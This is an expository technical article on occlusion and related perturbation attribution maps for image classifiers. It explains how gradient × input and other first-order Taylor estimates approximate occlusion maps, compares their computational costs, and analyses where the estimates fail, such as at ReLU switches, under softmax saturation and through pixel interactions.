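# Gradient-based approximations to occlusion and other perturbation attribution maps for image classifiers

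## What does an occlusion map measure, and why is it slow to compute?

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a score for each of a fixed set of classes, such as "goldfish" or "ostrich". Attribution methods explain one such output by scoring each part of the picture for its contribution, usually shown as a heatmap, or attribution map. Perturbation methods compute these scores by hiding or altering parts of the picture, running the classifier again and recording how the output changes. Occlusion, the simplest perturbation method, covers one patch at a time. It needs no access to the classifier's internals and its result is easy to describe, but one heatmap can take thousands of runs, and some variants take hundreds of thousands. Gradient-based approximations estimate the same changes from the derivatives of the output with respect to the pixels, which can be computed in one or a few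 passes through a neural network.

### Scores and gradients

Much of the work on occlusion concerns convolutional neural networks. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, trained a typical one on 1.3 million photographs from ImageNet, a public collection sorted into 1,000 classes. The network takes a crop of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each. Its lower layers slide learned filters over the previous layer's output and set negative results to zero. Some then keep only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. The top layers combine the results into one number per class.

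That number is the class's logit, written z(c) for class c. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one: p(c) = exp z(c) / Σ exp z(j), where the sum runs over all classes j. A forward pass is one run of the network from image to output. We write f(x) for the classifier output that a user wants to explain for the image x, which can be a logit or a probability.

The gradient of f lists its partial derivatives, one for each colour value of each pixel. *SmoothGrad* (2017) describes it as the difference that a tiny change in each pixel would make to the class score. Backpropagation, which is also used to train the network, computes all 150,528 derivatives for a 224 × 224 colour image in one backward pass from output to input. Multiplying each derivative by the change in its colour value and adding the products gives a first estimate of the change in the output.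 This estimate can fail for occlusion because covering a patch is not a tiny change.

### The sliding patch

Zeiler and Fergus introduced their occlusion experiment to test whether a classifier that names an object correctly has located the object or relies on its surroundings. They slid a grey square over test photographs and plotted the probability of the correct class against the square's position. In a picture of a Pomeranian, the probability dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the most probable class became "tennis ball" if a nearby ball was still visible. In a picture of a car, the most strongly activated feature map responded to lettering on the bodywork, but the class probability was most sensitive to covering the wheel.

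The quantity behind such a map is a plain difference. For a patch P,

occlusion effect of P = f(x) − f(x with P replaced).

A positive value means that occluding the patch lowered the output, so the patch counted as evidence for the class. A negative value means that occluding it raised the output, often because the patch supported a competing class. The occlusion figures in the appendix to *Grad-CAM* (2016) mark evidence for the class in blue, while other papers mark it in red.

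The full procedure has few steps:

1. Run the classifier on the unaltered image and store f(x).
2. Place a patch of k × k pixels in the top left corner and overwrite the pixels under it with a replacement value, such as grey.
3. Run the classifier on the altered image and subtract the result from f(x).
4. Write the difference into the map at the patch's position.
5. Move the patch by a fixed number of pixels, the stride, and repeat from left to right and top to bottom until the patch has crossed the whole image.

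When the stride is smaller than the patch, neighbouring patches overlap and most pixels receive several scores. *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (2021) gives a version that adds the differences of all patches covering a pixel. Other versions average the differences, or keep one value per patch position, which produces a smaller map.

For an image n pixels wide, a patch k pixels wide and a stride of s, the patch has ((n − k)/s + 1)² positions that lie fully inside the image, and each requires one forward pass. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) reports that dense sliding over a 224 × 224 image was prohibitively slow, and instead uses a 29 × 29 patch with stride 3. This gives a 66 × 66 map, which requires 4,356 altered images.

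### The choices behind an "exact" map

According to the same paper, patch size, stride and colour are chosen heuristically and can change the heatmap radically. In *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, for example, Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017) varied the size of the removed window on AlexNet, an early convolutional network. Removing a single pixel had a measurable effect, which they had not expected, although the signs of the single-pixel scores were hard to make sense of. Larger windows gave smoother maps, and very large ones gave blurred maps. Judging by how the maps looked, they chose 10 × 10 pixels as a good compromise between sharpness and smoothness. *Grad-CAM* tested masks from 10 × 10 to 90 × 90 and chose 35 × 35 for much the same reason, also based on how the maps looked.

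Zintgraf and colleagues also noted that the maps for large windows were not simple averages of the maps for small ones. This is because pixels interact, so the effect of removing a hundred of them together differs from the sum of a hundred separate removals. For example, removing one eye may change the classifier's score little while the other eye is visible, but removing both may change it a lot. Smoothing the map for one patch size therefore does not produce the map for another.

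The replacement value is harder to choose, because whatever fills the patch is itself a piece of image, and no input means "nothing here" to a classifier. Zeiler and Fergus used grey, and *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes a later variant with random pixel values. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* fills the gap with plausible content from an inpainting network. A poor choice can mislead the classifier. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) note that an oval piece of image on a plain canvas may get a high probability for "balloon". Blurring avoids such sharp edges, but they found that blurring a small region hides little, since a good classifier can recover the missing detail from the surroundings. A grey square also produces pictures unlike anything in the training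 data. To address this, *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* multiplies each altered image's probability by an "inlier score", which measures how ordinary the image is as an input.

The last choice is whether to record a class's logit or its probability. Suppose a classifier has two classes with logits of 10 and 0, and removing a patch lowers the first logit to 5. The logit halves, but the probability falls by less than 0.007. If removing the patch instead lowers both logits by the same large amount, the logit map shows a strong effect and the probability map shows none. Zintgraf and colleagues found this pattern in real images. For a photograph of elephants, AlexNet's three highest-scoring classes were all kinds of elephant. Their logit maps looked alike because similar features support all three classes, but their probability maps differed and highlighted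 the ears, which distinguished one kind from the others. The logit map is therefore more useful for explaining why the network recognised an elephant at all, and the probability map for explaining why it chose this kind.

An occlusion map is exact only for a stated patch size, stride, replacement value and output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) argues that a result from any attribution method has meaning only relative to the assumptions that define it, and that a study should report those assumptions. A gradient estimate that matches the map of the logit made with grey patches may differ widely from the map of the probability made with blurred patches.

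### Other ways to perturb an image

Gradients also serve to approximate four relatives of occlusion, which differ in what they hide at once and in how they combine the outputs.

**Prediction difference analysis** replaces the single grey patch with many plausible fillings. Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko proposed it in 2008 for classifiers in general, and Zintgraf and colleagues adapted it to images. For each k × k window, they sample new contents from a multivariate normal distribution, conditioned on the surrounding pixels in a somewhat larger patch. They run the classifier on each filled-in image and average the class probabilities. The window's score is the "weight of evidence", log₂ odds(c given x) − log₂ odds(c without the window), where the odds are p/(1 − p). If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the odds fall from 9 to 1 and the window scores about 3.2. Each pixel receives the average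 score of all windows that contain it. A region scores highly only if it matters to the class and is hard to predict from its neighbours. A patch of uniform sky scores close to zero because the sampler fills it with sky again.

**LIME** hides many regions at once and fits a simple model to the results. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) divide the image into superpixels, which are connected areas of similar pixels. They grey out random subsets and record the class probability for each altered image. A linear regression then predicts that probability from a list of ones and zeros marking which superpixels were visible, and its coefficients are the scores. The regression gives more weight to samples close to the original image and keeps only a limited number of superpixels. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) describes the same steps for scanned documents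 and compares segmentation methods, because the segmentation determines which regions can receive a score. Ribeiro and colleagues note one limitation of their method. If a classifier labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", no set of visible or hidden superpixels can express the reason.

**RISE** (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation) uses random masks instead of superpixels. Petsiuk and colleagues draw a random 7 × 7 grid of zeros and ones, enlarge it smoothly to the size of the image, shift it by a random amount and multiply the image by it, so that about half the picture fades to black. They repeat this 4,000 times for VGG-16 and 8,000 times for ResNet-50. The map is the average of the masks, each weighted by the class probability the network gives its masked image. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows that, apart from the smoothing of the masks, a pixel's score equals the mean prediction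 over the masked images in which that pixel stays visible. An irrelevant pixel therefore scores about the overall mean instead of zero. The scores still rank pixels in the same order as the difference between the mean output with the pixel visible and the mean output with it hidden. When every pixel has an even chance of staying visible, its score equals the overall mean plus half that difference.

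**Shapley values** come from the theory of cooperative games, where they divide a joint payoff among the players. Here the players are the pixels or regions. Imagine revealing them one by one in random order, starting from an image that consists only of replacement values, and noting how much the output changes when region i appears. The average of that change over all orders is the Shapley value of i. With d regions and v(S) for the output when only the set S is visible, it is

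φ(i) = Σ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! × (v(S with i) − v(S)),

summed over all sets S that do not contain i. Sarpong and Commey give a small example that shows the difference from occlusion. Let the output be the product of two pixels, both equal to 1, with replacement value 0. Occluding either pixel alone destroys the whole output, so occlusion gives each of them a score of 1, and the scores add up to twice the output. The Shapley values are ½ and ½ and add up correctly. If the replacement values are 1 and 0 instead, the first pixel receives nothing and the second receives everything.

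*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), in which Lundberg and Lee introduced the name SHAP, uses results from game theory to single out these values among all methods whose scores add up in this way. Those results don't define what "hidden" means, so the replacement problem remains. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), Samek, Montavon and colleagues treat Shapley attribution as a form of occlusion analysis with a much broader set of occlusion patterns. An exact calculation is slow because it needs the output for all 2^d sets, which is about 563 trillion for even a coarse 7 × 7 grid of regions. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) surveys ways to avoid this calculation, including sampling feature combinations and KernelSHAP, which fits a weighted linear regression much as LIME does but with weights that lead to the Shapley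 values.

### Counting the forward passes

Computing an occlusion map one pixel at a time takes 50,176 forward passes for a 224 × 224 image. *Black-Box Saliency Map Generation Using Bayesian Optimisation* (2020) describes this as typically infeasible for larger images and gives a coarser grid as the usual remedy. In *Bridging Human and Model Attention*, Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026) put pixel-by-pixel occlusion at up to several hours per image, whereas a gradient needs a single backward pass. Hiding patches instead of single pixels reduces the number of forward passes only if the patches move in large steps. Patches of 10 × 10 pixels need about 500 passes when laid side by side, but almost as many as single pixels when moved one pixel at a time.

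Prediction difference analysis combines that stride with repeated sampling. Zhou and Kainz (2018), in *Efficient Image Evidence Analysis of CNN Classification Results*, calculated how long this takes before proposing a faster version. With 224 × 224 window positions and ten samples at each, the classifier has to process 501,760 images, or 3,136 batches of 160. On an Nvidia Tesla K80, a data-centre graphics card launched in 2014, VGG-16 took 3,301 milliseconds per batch, or about 172 minutes for one heatmap. Drawing the samples on a desktop processor added roughly five minutes.

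The count is slightly too high by their own formula. A 10 × 10 window that stays inside the image has 215 positions in each direction, which gives 215 × 215 × 10 = 462,250 images. At the same speed, these take about 159 minutes, roughly 8 per cent less than the original count would take.

Zintgraf and colleagues reported average times of 20, 30 and 70 minutes per image for AlexNet, GoogLeNet and VGG. Multiplying Zhou and Kainz's batch times by the full 3,136 batches gives similar estimates for AlexNet and GoogLeNet, about 18 and 33 minutes, but the VGG estimate of 172 minutes is about two and a half times the measured time. The two groups used different set-ups, so the 172 minutes is best read as the time on one card with one batch size.

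The table roughly compares the methods' running times, based on the K80 batch time for VGG-16 and the number of altered images each method needs at published settings. It leaves out all other work, such as sampling, segmentation and regression.

| Method and setting | Altered images | Time at 3.3 s per 160 images |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, 1,000 samples | 1,000 | about 20 seconds |
| RISE on VGG-16, 4,000 masks | 4,000 | about 1.4 minutes |
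| Occlusion, 29 × 29 patch, stride 3 | 4,356 | about 1.5 minutes |
| Occlusion of every single pixel | 50,176 | about 17 minutes |
| Prediction difference analysis, 10 × 10 window, 10 samples | 462,250 | about 159 minutes |

These figures are for hardware and networks more than a decade old, and current cards are far faster, but the ratios between the rows depend only on the counts. Even the methods with lower counts were sometimes slow in practice. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues reported that each LIME explanation of Google's Inception network took about ten minutes.

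The methods that take more computation also involve approximation. Zhou and Kainz regard the ten samples per window as a source of error, whereas Zintgraf and colleagues saw no significant difference when they drew more. Petsiuk and colleagues concede that RISE maps are sometimes noisy because a few thousand masks cover only a small fraction of the possible ones. For methods that rely on sampling, the "exact" map used to judge a gradient estimate is therefore itself an estimate that varies somewhat between runs.

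### Agreement and faithfulness

A gradient-based approximation to an occlusion map can be tested for agreement and for faithfulness. Agreement is how closely it matches the exact map computed with the same patch size, replacement value and output. Faithfulness is how well a map reflects what the classifier's output depends on. It needs a separate test, and comparison with human judgement cannot serve as that test. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a car on a road. If the classifier relies partly on the road, a faithful map must highlight the road, but a score based on a hand-drawn box around the car will penalize the map for doing so.

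"RISE: Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation of Black-box Models" proposed deletion and insertion scores for evaluating attribution maps. The deletion test removes pixels from the image, starting with those the map ranks as most important, and measures the area under the curve of the class probability as it falls. A lower score is better. The insertion test adds pixels to a blurred copy of the image in the same order, and a higher score is better.

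A gradient estimate can closely match the exact occlusion map and still do poorly on such tests, because the exact map may do poorly itself. On ResNet-50, Petsiuk and colleagues measured a deletion score of 0.142 for sliding-window occlusion and 0.123 for Grad-CAM, a gradient-based method that weights the feature maps of a late layer by their gradients. The insertion scores were 0.662 for occlusion and 0.677 for Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM also did better on both tests for VGG-16. A gradient estimate that reproduced this occlusion map perfectly would therefore have scored worse than Grad-CAM, which is not designed to approximate occlusion. The comparison used only one large window of 64 × 64 pixels with a stride of 8, and a finer occlusion map might have scored as well as Grad-CAM.

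## How can one gradient stand in for thousands of occlusions?

If the classifier were a linear function of the pixel values, its gradient would be enough to calculate the effect of covering any patch, without the forward passes that an exact occlusion map requires. The one-gradient estimate is a first-order Taylor approximation, which uses the gradient at the original image and treats it as constant between that image and the occluded one.

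### Deriving the estimate

Treat the image x as a list of numbers x(i), one for each colour value of each pixel, and let v be an image of the same size that holds the replacement values. A mask m has a 1 for every value that stays visible and a 0 for every value to hide. The occluded image is

x′ = m ⊙ x + (1 − m) ⊙ v,

where ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Subtracting the original image leaves only the change:

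x′ − x = (1 − m) ⊙ (v − x).

This is zero wherever the image stays visible and v(i) − x(i) wherever the patch covers it. Now write g(i) for the partial derivative of f with respect to x(i), taken at the original image. The first-order expansion of f around x is

f(x′) ≈ f(x) + Σ g(i) × (x′(i) − x(i)).

The visible values drop out of the sum, so that

f(x′) ≈ f(x) − Σ g(i) × (x(i) − v(i)), summed over the hidden values only.

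The occlusion effect is f(x) − f(x′), and the estimate follows directly:

**estimated drop = Σ g(i) × (x(i) − v(i)), summed over the hidden values.**

One forward and one backward pass provide everything on the right-hand side. Uchiyama, Sogi and colleagues (2022) publish this derivation for video classifiers in *Adaptive occlusion sensitivity analysis for visually explaining video recognition networks*. Their masks follow a moving object from frame to frame, but the algebra is the same for a still image.

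### A worked example

Suppose a patch covers four pixels of a greyscale image, where pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The table lists each pixel's value and gradient, and its term in the sum when the patch is grey, black or white.

| Pixel | Value x | Gradient g | x − v for grey (v = 0.4) | Term for grey | Term for black (v = 0) | Term for white (v = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
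| 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.18 | −0.02 |
| 2 | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.5 | −0.05 | −0.09 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.05 | −0.2 | −0.01 | 0.01 | −0.04 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Estimated drop | | | | **0.04** | **0.10** | **−0.05** |

The grey patch lowers the output by an estimated 0.04. Pixel 1 accounts for most of this drop, since darkening it would lower the output. Darkening pixel 2 would raise the output, so its term is negative. Pixel 3 is darker than the patch, so covering it brightens it, and its positive gradient implies a small rise in the output.

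The black and white patches need no further run of the network, because the gradient stays the same and only the differences x − v change. For a uniform patch of brightness v, the estimate is Σ g(i)x(i) − v × Σ g(i), which here equals 0.10 − 0.15v. This falls as the patch gets brighter and changes sign at v = ⅔, so the same four pixels count as evidence for the class under a black patch and against it under a white one. Because the estimate is linear in v, its average over many random replacements depends only on their mean. Switching from the logit to the probability does require another backward pass, because the two have different gradients.

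The terms for the grey patch partly cancel, and the estimate should include that cancellation. Uchiyama and colleagues also propose a variant meant to count only the pixels whose replacement would lower the output, which would give this patch 0.10 instead of 0.04. They report better deletion and insertion scores with this variant, but it no longer estimates the effect of removing the whole patch.

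### From the plain gradient to gradient × input

Gradient maps for ImageNet classifiers appeared at almost the same time as Zeiler and Fergus's occlusion experiment. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) wanted to rank the pixels of an image by their influence on a class score. They began with a linear score, in which the size of a pixel's weight shows its importance, and then used a first-order expansion to apply the same reasoning to a deep network. Their map shows the largest absolute gradient across the three colour channels at each pixel. They noted that Baehrens and colleagues had used a similar technique for Bayesian classification in 2010.

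The maps contained information about where objects were. Simonyan and colleagues passed them to a segmentation algorithm and entered the result in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge. Their error was 46.4 per cent, against 29.9 per cent for the winner, but their network had been trained only on image labels, without boxes drawn around objects.

A plain gradient map still measures something different from an occlusion map. Simonyan and colleagues write that it indicates which pixels "need to be changed the least to affect the class score the most". It compares the effects of the same very small change to each pixel, and includes neither a replacement value nor how far each pixel would have to move to reach one. Taking the absolute value also removes the distinction between evidence for the class and evidence against it, and taking the maximum over colours matches no occlusion, since a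 patch changes all three colour values at once. In the worked example, pixel 1 has four times the gradient of pixel 3, but covering pixel 3 with a white patch affects the class score twice as much, because pixel 3 is nearly black and its value changes much more.

In *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) illustrate the difference between local and global attribution with two investments. The total capital after ten years is 1.05 times the first plus 10 times the second. An investor with one more dollar should put it into the second, which has the larger slope. But if the investor had put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first would account for $105,000 of the final capital and the second for only $10,000. (The paper prints $1,000 for the last figure, but its total of $115,000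 requires $10,000.) Ancona and colleagues call the slopes a local attribution and the contributions a global one. Occlusion is global, and multiplying the gradient by x − v turns a local attribution into an estimate of a global one.

When the replacement value is zero, x − v equals x and the estimate becomes gradient × input. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, recommended this product as a substantial improvement on the plain gradient and identified it as a first-order estimate of the effect of setting the input to zero. They added the products for the three colour values to get one score per pixel, which estimates the effect of occluding the whole pixel by replacing all three values together. Sarpong and Commey describe gradient × input as the first-order term of an expansion "around the origin", which is slightly loose, because the expansion is around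 the image, where the gradient is computed, and is evaluated at the all-zero input.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output score back through the network and divides it at each unit in proportion to what each input contributed. Shrikumar and colleagues also proved that the basic LRP rule reduces to gradient × input if the network's activation functions are piecewise linear and the calculation includes the bias terms. Under those conditions, LRP heatmaps made with the basic rule also estimate occlusion with zeros from one gradient.

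The colour that a zero input represents depends on how the network's input is scaled. Simonyan and colleagues trained their network on images centred on zero, so a zero input corresponds to the average training image. Ancona and colleagues scaled ImageNet pictures to run from −1 to 1, which makes zero a middle grey. Their handwritten digits had a background of −1 and strokes of 1, so a zero pixel was halfway between the two. Two gradient × input maps of the same photograph can therefore approximate occlusion with patches of different colours, and a user who wants a match with an exact occlusion map must check that both maps use the same patch colour.

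Replacing pixels with black also makes the map favour bright pixels and neglect dark ones, even if the object of interest is black. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021) point out in *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* that white pixels differ from a black replacement by nearly 255 on the usual scale, and black pixels by almost nothing. This bias comes from the replacement value, not the gradient. An exact occlusion map made with black patches has it too, because painting black over black changes nothing. Deng and colleagues consider shifting every pixel by the same amount, which removes the bias, but they note that such a shift usually makes little difference to the output.

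### One gradient for every patch

Each term in the estimate depends on one colour value, its replacement and its slope at the unaltered image. It does not depend on which other pixels the patch covers. The estimate for a patch is therefore the sum of the estimates for its pixels, and a single gradient is enough for a complete map:

1. Run the network forward and backward once and store the gradient.
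2. Multiply each gradient value by x − v and add the three products at each pixel. This gives the single-pixel map.
3. For each patch position, add up the single-pixel scores under the patch and write the total into the new map.

A different patch size or stride requires only step 3, and a different replacement value requires steps 2 and 3. Neither requires the network.

Step 3 is a moving sum, and a table of running totals makes it fast. Let T(r, c) be the sum of all single-pixel scores in the first r rows and the first c columns. For a patch that covers rows a to b and columns p to q, the total is

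T(b, q) − T(a − 1, q) − T(b, p − 1) + T(a − 1, p − 1).

The subtractions remove everything above the patch and everything to its left, and the last term adds back the corner that they removed twice. Each patch needs four numbers from the table, whether it is 5 pixels wide or 100.

For the 29 × 29 patch with stride 3 described earlier, 4,356 short sums replace 4,356 forward passes. This saves even more computation when a user wants to compare patch sizes. A 224 × 224 image contains 3,771,600 square patches, counting every size and position, and one gradient gives an estimate for all of them. Patches can also be other shapes. One can estimate the effect of hiding one of LIME's superpixels by adding the single-pixel scores inside its outline. One version of occlusion gives each pixel the total of all the patches covering it, and a second moving sum over the patch scores produces that map.

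Every estimated large-patch map is a blurred copy of the same single-pixel map, so it contains no new information about the classifier. Exact large-patch maps do add information, because they include the interactions between pixels that Zintgraf and colleagues noted. A large patch makes the estimated map look better because summation evens out some of the noise that *SmoothGrad* describes as typical of raw gradient maps, but this smoothness doesn't show that the estimated map agrees with the exact one.

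### What the estimate requires

Unlike occlusion, the estimate requires the classifier's gradients. Software such as PyTorch computes them automatically when the network's weights are available, but someone who can only submit pictures to an online service and read the scores cannot obtain them by backpropagation.

The output must also be close to linear in the pixel values over the full range of the change. Ancona and colleagues show why with an exact formula, in which setting one feature to zero lowers the output by the feature's value times the output's average slope between zero and that value. Gradient × input uses the slope at the feature's value instead of the average. If the output is x² and x = 1, the slope at x = 1 is 2 and the average slope is 1, so the estimated drop is twice the true one.

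Uchiyama and colleagues justify the approximation by assuming that occlusion changes the input only a little, since the hidden region is typically small. This is only partly convincing, because a small region limits how many pixels change but not how much each one changes. A single pixel can still go from white to black.

Finally, the hidden pixels must not interact. Deng and colleagues show that the exact effect of a patch consists of the first-order terms of its pixels, the higher-order terms of each pixel alone and the interaction terms among the pixels in the patch. The one-gradient estimate keeps only the first-order terms. In the earlier example, the output is the product of two pixels, both equal to 1. The output is linear in either pixel while the other stays fixed, so the estimate of 1 for hiding either one is exact. For a patch that hides both, the estimate is 2, but the output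 can only fall from 1 to 0, and this error comes entirely from the interaction. Zhou and Kainz similarly object that the maps of Simonyan and colleagues cannot measure a pixel's relevance accurately because they ignore higher-order interactions.

### Where the estimate is exact

A linear classifier meets both mathematical conditions. Let its logit be f(x) = Σ w(i)x(i) + b. For any patch,

f(x) − f(x′) = Σ w(i)x(i) + b − Σ w(i)x′(i) − b = Σ w(i) × (x(i) − x′(i)).

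Outside the patch, x′(i) equals x(i), so those terms are zero. Inside it, x′(i) equals v(i), which leaves the sum Σ w(i) × (x(i) − v(i)) over the hidden values. The gradient of f is always the list of weights w(i), so this sum equals the one-gradient estimate, and the two maps match exactly for every image, patch shape and replacement value. This holds only for the logit, because softmax makes the probability non-linear even when every logit is linear.

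Ancona and colleagues prove a broader version of this. They compare gradient × input with single-feature occlusion and three other attribution methods, including LRP, all with a zero replacement. On a linear model, the five methods give identical scores, and the scores of any set of features add up to the drop from removing the whole set. They also claim the converse, that this additivity holds for all five methods and all sets only if the model is linear. Their proof relies on the idea that every non-linear model contains two features that interact, which is not quite right, since x₁² + x₂² is non-linear and has no interaction. This example doesn't refute the converse, because gradient × input gives the wrong score for each single feature.

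In a network built from linear layers, rectified linear units (ReLUs, which set negative values to zero) and max pooling (which keeps the largest value in a neighbourhood), each ReLU and pooling step acts as a switch that the original image sets. As Simonyan and colleagues describe it, the gradient passes back through a ReLU only if its input was positive, and through a pooling step only to the position that held the largest value. While all the switches stay as they are, the logit is a linear function of the pixels, with the gradient as its weights. The gradient therefore gives the exact logit drop for any patch that flips no switch. A faint change to a single pixel may well flip none, but a grey square over a dog's face is likely to flip many, and those flips cause all of the error in the estimated drop.

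## When does the one-gradient estimate go wrong?

The error of the one-gradient estimate is the remainder of the Taylor expansion, meaning everything the expansion leaves out after its first-order term. Write δ(i) for the change x(i) − v(i) in each hidden value, and set δ(i) to zero for the visible ones. If f has continuous second derivatives, then

**true drop = Σ g(i)δ(i) − ½ Σ Σ H(i, j)δ(i)δ(j).**

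H(i, j) is the second derivative of f with respect to x(i) and x(j), evaluated at some point on the straight line between the original and the occluded image. The first sum is the estimate, and the second part, which runs over all pairs of hidden values, is the amount by which the estimate exceeds the true drop.

Terms with i = j arise when the slope for a single value changes as that value moves, as in the x² example. Terms with i ≠ j are interactions between values, as in the product of two pixels. Every term multiplies two pixel changes, so large changes make the estimate disproportionately worse. If H stays roughly constant, fading a patch halfway to grey halves the estimate but cuts the error to a quarter.

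Larger patches also contain more pairs of colour values that can interact. A 10 × 10 patch has 300 colour values and 44,850 pairs, while a 29 × 29 patch has 2,523 values and about 3.2 million pairs. The error doesn't necessarily grow in proportion to the number of pairs, because many pairs may hardly interact and interaction terms of opposite sign cancel.

### Kinks in a ReLU network

The formula above doesn't apply to the logits of a ReLU network, because their slopes change abruptly. The logits are linear in the pixels as long as no ReLU turns on or off and no pooling maximum moves to a different input. *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* (Singla, Wallace and colleagues, 2019) writes them as Wᵀx + b, where each column of W is the gradient of one class's logit. Their second derivatives are therefore zero almost everywhere.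 They fail to exist only at the boundaries between linear pieces, where a ReLU's input is exactly zero or two values tie for the maximum in a pooling step, and these boundaries take up no volume in the space of images.

*LibraGrad* (Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar, 2024) uses the same property to explain why gradient methods work comparatively well on older convolutional networks. Convolutions, average pooling, skip connections and batch normalisation at test time preserve this property.

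The gradient still jumps at every boundary. VGG-16 applies about 13.6 million ReLUs to a 224 × 224 image, and each one can switch. Suppose the straight line from the original to the occluded image passes through several linear pieces, piece k takes up a fraction t(k) of the line, and g(i, k) is the gradient in that piece. Then

**true drop = Σ t(k) × Σ g(i, k)δ(i),**

where the outer sum runs over the pieces and the inner sum over the hidden values. The one-gradient estimate uses the first piece's gradient for the whole line. (Integrated gradients instead averages gradients along a line like this one.)

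Adding a second-order term at the original image doesn't help, because that term and all higher ones are zero. The derivatives at a point inside one linear piece give no information about where the next boundary lies or how steep the function is beyond it.

### Two small examples

Two functions of two pixels show both directions of error. Removing a pixel means setting it to zero.

| Output and starting point | Removed | Estimated drop | True drop |
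|---|---|---|---|
| f = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) at (1, 0.5) | x₁ | 1 | 0.5 |
| | x₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| | both | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| h = min(1, x₁ + x₂) at (1, 1) | x₁ | 0 | 0 |
| | x₂ | 0 | 0 |
| | both | 0 | 1 |

The first function is a single ReLU whose output is positive only when the two pixels sum to more than 1. At (1, 0.5) its output is 0.5 and its slope is 1 for both pixels. When x₁ falls from 1 to 0, the output reaches zero halfway and stays there, so the estimate is twice the true drop. When x₂ falls from 0.5 to 0, the output reaches zero only at the end, so the estimate is exact. When both fall together, the output reaches zero a third of the way, so the estimate is three times the true drop.

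The estimate for removing both pixels is too high by 1. Half of that is the error in the estimate for removing x₁ alone. The other half comes from the interaction between the pixels, since the true drops from removing each one separately add up to 1, but removing both together causes a drop of only 0.5.

The second function is saturated. Either pixel alone is enough to keep the output at its maximum of 1, like either eye in the earlier example. The gradient at (1, 1) is zero, so the estimate for removing both pixels is also zero, although the output falls from 1 to 0. The output falls only in the second half of the line, where the pixels sum to less than 1.

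The exact single-pixel map for this function is also all zeros. The two single-pixel maps therefore agree, but neither shows that the output depends on the pixels. An exact map with a patch large enough to cover both pixels does show this, but the single-pixel estimates under that patch still sum to zero.

### The softmax

Estimating a probability adds another source of error, even when no switch flips. The derivative of p(c) with respect to its own logit is p(c)(1 − p(c)), and with respect to another class's logit it is −p(c)p(j). When the classifier is nearly certain of class c, all these derivatives are close to zero. *Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier findings that gradients often vanish when the score to be explained is near its maximum.

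If the logits of two classes differ by 10, the first class has a probability of 0.99995. A patch that lowers this difference by 12 reduces that probability to 0.12, a drop of 0.88. The initial slope of the probability is 0.000045 per unit of logit difference, so the one-gradient estimate is a drop of 0.0005, more than 1,600 times too small. If the logits were equal at the start, the same change would give an estimated drop of 3, which is impossible for a probability.

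Using the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), avoids this problem for two classes, because the log-odds are the difference between the logits. The estimated log-odds fall from 10 to −2, which converts to the correct probability of 0.12. This still takes one backward pass. With more classes, the log-odds still change nonlinearly when a competing class becomes much stronger, as "tennis ball" did when Zeiler and Fergus covered the dog's face.

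### Second-order corrections

Singla and colleagues tested what a second-order term adds to gradient maps. They worked with the cross-entropy loss, which is −ln p(c) for the class c. For a ReLU network, they derived its matrix of second derivatives exactly:

**H = W(diag(p) − ppᵀ)Wᵀ,**

where p lists the class probabilities and diag(p) is the matrix with those probabilities on its diagonal. The second-order term for a patch then equals half the variance of the changes in the logits across classes, weighted by the classes' probabilities. All of this curvature comes from the softmax. Someone who has the gradients of all the logits could instead estimate each logit after occlusion and apply the softmax to the results, which is exact if no switch flips.

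In the two-class example, the true rise in the loss is 2.13. The first-order estimate is 0.0005 and the second-order estimate is 0.0038, about seven times larger but still more than 500 times too small.

Singla and colleagues scored individual pixels rather than estimating the effects of patches. Their method searches for the change to the image that maximizes the increase in loss predicted by the expansion, minus a penalty for large changes. Each pixel's score is the size of its change. Without the second-order term and with only the penalty on squared changes, this gives the ordinary gradient map, up to scale. They proved that the second-order map becomes proportional to the gradient map when the predicted class has a probability close to 1 and there are many classes.

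For 1,000 ImageNet images on ResNet-50, the two maps were nearly the same at high confidence and differed substantially at low confidence. A variant of ResNet-50 with sigmoid functions, which aren't piecewise linear, showed a similar trend.

This result supports using first-order maps to rank pixels when the classifier is confident. It is weaker evidence about occlusion, because Singla and colleagues scaled the maps to the same overall size before comparing them. Proportional maps can predict very different drops, as the two-class example shows. Singla and colleagues conjectured that second-order maps are more faithful at low confidence, but did not test this against actual changes in the output.

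They also added a penalty that favours changing few pixels, meant to account for interdependent features. But in the first-order version, the problem splits into a separate one for each pixel, and the solution is the gradient with its small entries set to zero and the rest shrunk. This may clean up a map, but it adds no information about interactions between features.

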